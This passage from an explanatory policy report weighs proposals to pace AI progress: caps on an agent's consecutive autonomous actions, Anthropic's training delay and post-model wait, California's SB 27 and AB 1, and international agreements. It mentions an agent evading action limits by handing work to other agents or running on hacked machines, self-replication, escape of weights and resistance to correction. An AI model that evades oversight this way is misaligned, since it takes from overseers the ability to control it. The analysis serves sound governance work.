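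Osogami would instead regulate how many actions an agent can take in a row on its own. An agent's abilities may come largely from the computing power it uses while working, which a training threshold does not measure. If an agent had to stop for human approval after every 50 actions, and copying itself took 200, a person would get at least three chances to notice. But a single action can start a program that does thousands of things, and an agent near its limit could hand the job to another agent. A regulator would therefore have to define an action carefully and count the actions of all the agents sharing a job together. An agent already running on a stolen or hacked machine would not have to obey the limit.

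### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The legislation would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei's preferred method is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a much more capable model, during which it could not use that model to improve future ones. He compares this to a "control rod", like those in Fermi's nuclear reactor.

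Suppose each new model is twice as capable as the last, and all research stops during the wait. A 90-day wait would allow at most four doublings a year, or 16-fold growth. A 14-day wait would allow 26 doublings, or 67-million-fold growth, which is no limit in practice. Research would also continue during the wait, because the company could keep using its previous model.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment and may lengthen it. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

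The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
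| 60–90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The training delay achieves so little because Anthropic's researchers keep working. When training starts in January, they can use whatever they have learned since November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, and all the figures are very uncertain.

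*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model, so its results are not independent confirmation. It finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) gets 84 days by assuming six more generations of models and no progress during the waits. Häggström calls even that delay inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not its competitors do.

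In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei described the six-week delay as "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, since a delay can greatly reduce a company's lead without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives.

The delay may help more against other processes. Its stated purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says it helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Better security for the weights could reduce the risk of self-replication even if research did not slow.

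Company measures are also hard for outsiders to rely on. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not slowdowns that each company decides on as it goes. Anthropic has since let METR's evaluators into the company, which should help with verification there, but its rivals do not have to adopt Anthropic's wait.

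### California's proposed speed limit

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced a bill called SB 27. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from April 2027 the bill would require developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research to wait for a set time before using a new model to automate that research. It would also cap the share of their computing power that they could devote to frontier research, including experiments, training and running AI agents. The bill does not yet specify the length of the wait or the size of the cap.

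A cap on the share of a company's computing power used for research would slow research only for a while. If research speed depends on computing power to the power 0.45, as in Kwa's calculation, halving the computing power for research would make it about 27 percent slower, or more if AI agents also ran short of chips. But if the company's total computing power tripled every year, half the old share would provide as much computing power as before in less than eight months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain the effect.

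Lifland and colleagues support the bill and hope it could gain as much as a year, but they list several ways around it:

- Both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones, which keep getting better.
- Developers choose how to measure their own computing power and could pick the method that makes their research share look smallest.
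- A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might find their way back to the developer.
- Independent checks on how companies divide their computing power would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

The bill might also come too late. The median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague of theirs, for AI that can fully automate AI research is May 2027, only a month after the limits would take effect.

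### Licences and treaties

A companion bill, AB 1, would come closer to the licensing system Arbel and colleagues want. Newsweek reports that it would require developers to assess severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally or releasing it. State-assigned evaluators would provide independent oversight, and the state could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. The legislature has not passed any of these bills.

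Officials with the power to stop training could end a dangerous process while it still depended on one company's computers. They could do much less about copies elsewhere or weights that people had already downloaded. They would also have to decide when a risk was unacceptable, and Lifland doubts that today's methods of risk assessment can settle that without dispute. He would still rather have governments decide than leave companies to weigh the benefits and risks of their own work.

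A state or country that acts alone may also fear losing its lead to others. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Anthropic has suggested a global agreement to slow or pause development, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the company wants to slow down.

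An agreement on AI would be harder to verify than one on missiles, which inspectors can count, because they would have to know what computer chips were doing as well as where they were. The same data centre can be used to train an AI model and to serve customers. An agreement could be limited to very large data centres, which are hard to hide, but more efficient methods would gradually let smaller ones do the same work.

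Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much an agreement would have to achieve. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will require many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. However, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be better to start with domestic rules before such an agreement is in place. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them respond to an escaped system but does not limit development.

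### Which processes each measure reaches

None of these measures limits society's overall dependence on AI, and only rules that bind several developers at once would ease the pressure to race. The table shows the status of these measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Processes it reaches | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force, code voluntary | AI research, self-replication, resistance to correction | Development, release and after incidents |
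| California's SB 53 | In force | Loss of control, including in internal AI research | Plans before release, most incident reports after harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar, with faster reports |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Would block state rules on developing models | Development |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None specifically, though audits could find faults | Development and use |
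| Clymer and colleagues' thresholds | Proposal | AI research, theft or escape of weights | Before AI automates most research |
| 2024 red line | Proposal | AI research, self-replication | Before a system has the ability |
| Osogami's limits | Proposal | Self-replication and other long tasks without supervision | While an agent is running |
| Anthropic's training delay | Until at least January 2027 | Mainly faults and theft of weights | Before training |
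| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary experiment | AI research at one company | Between training and internal use |
| California's SB 27 | Introduced | AI research, some competition | During research and before internal use |
| California's AB 1 | Introduced | AI research and other severe risks | Training, internal use and release |
| International pacing agreement | Proposal | AI research, competition | Before and during development |
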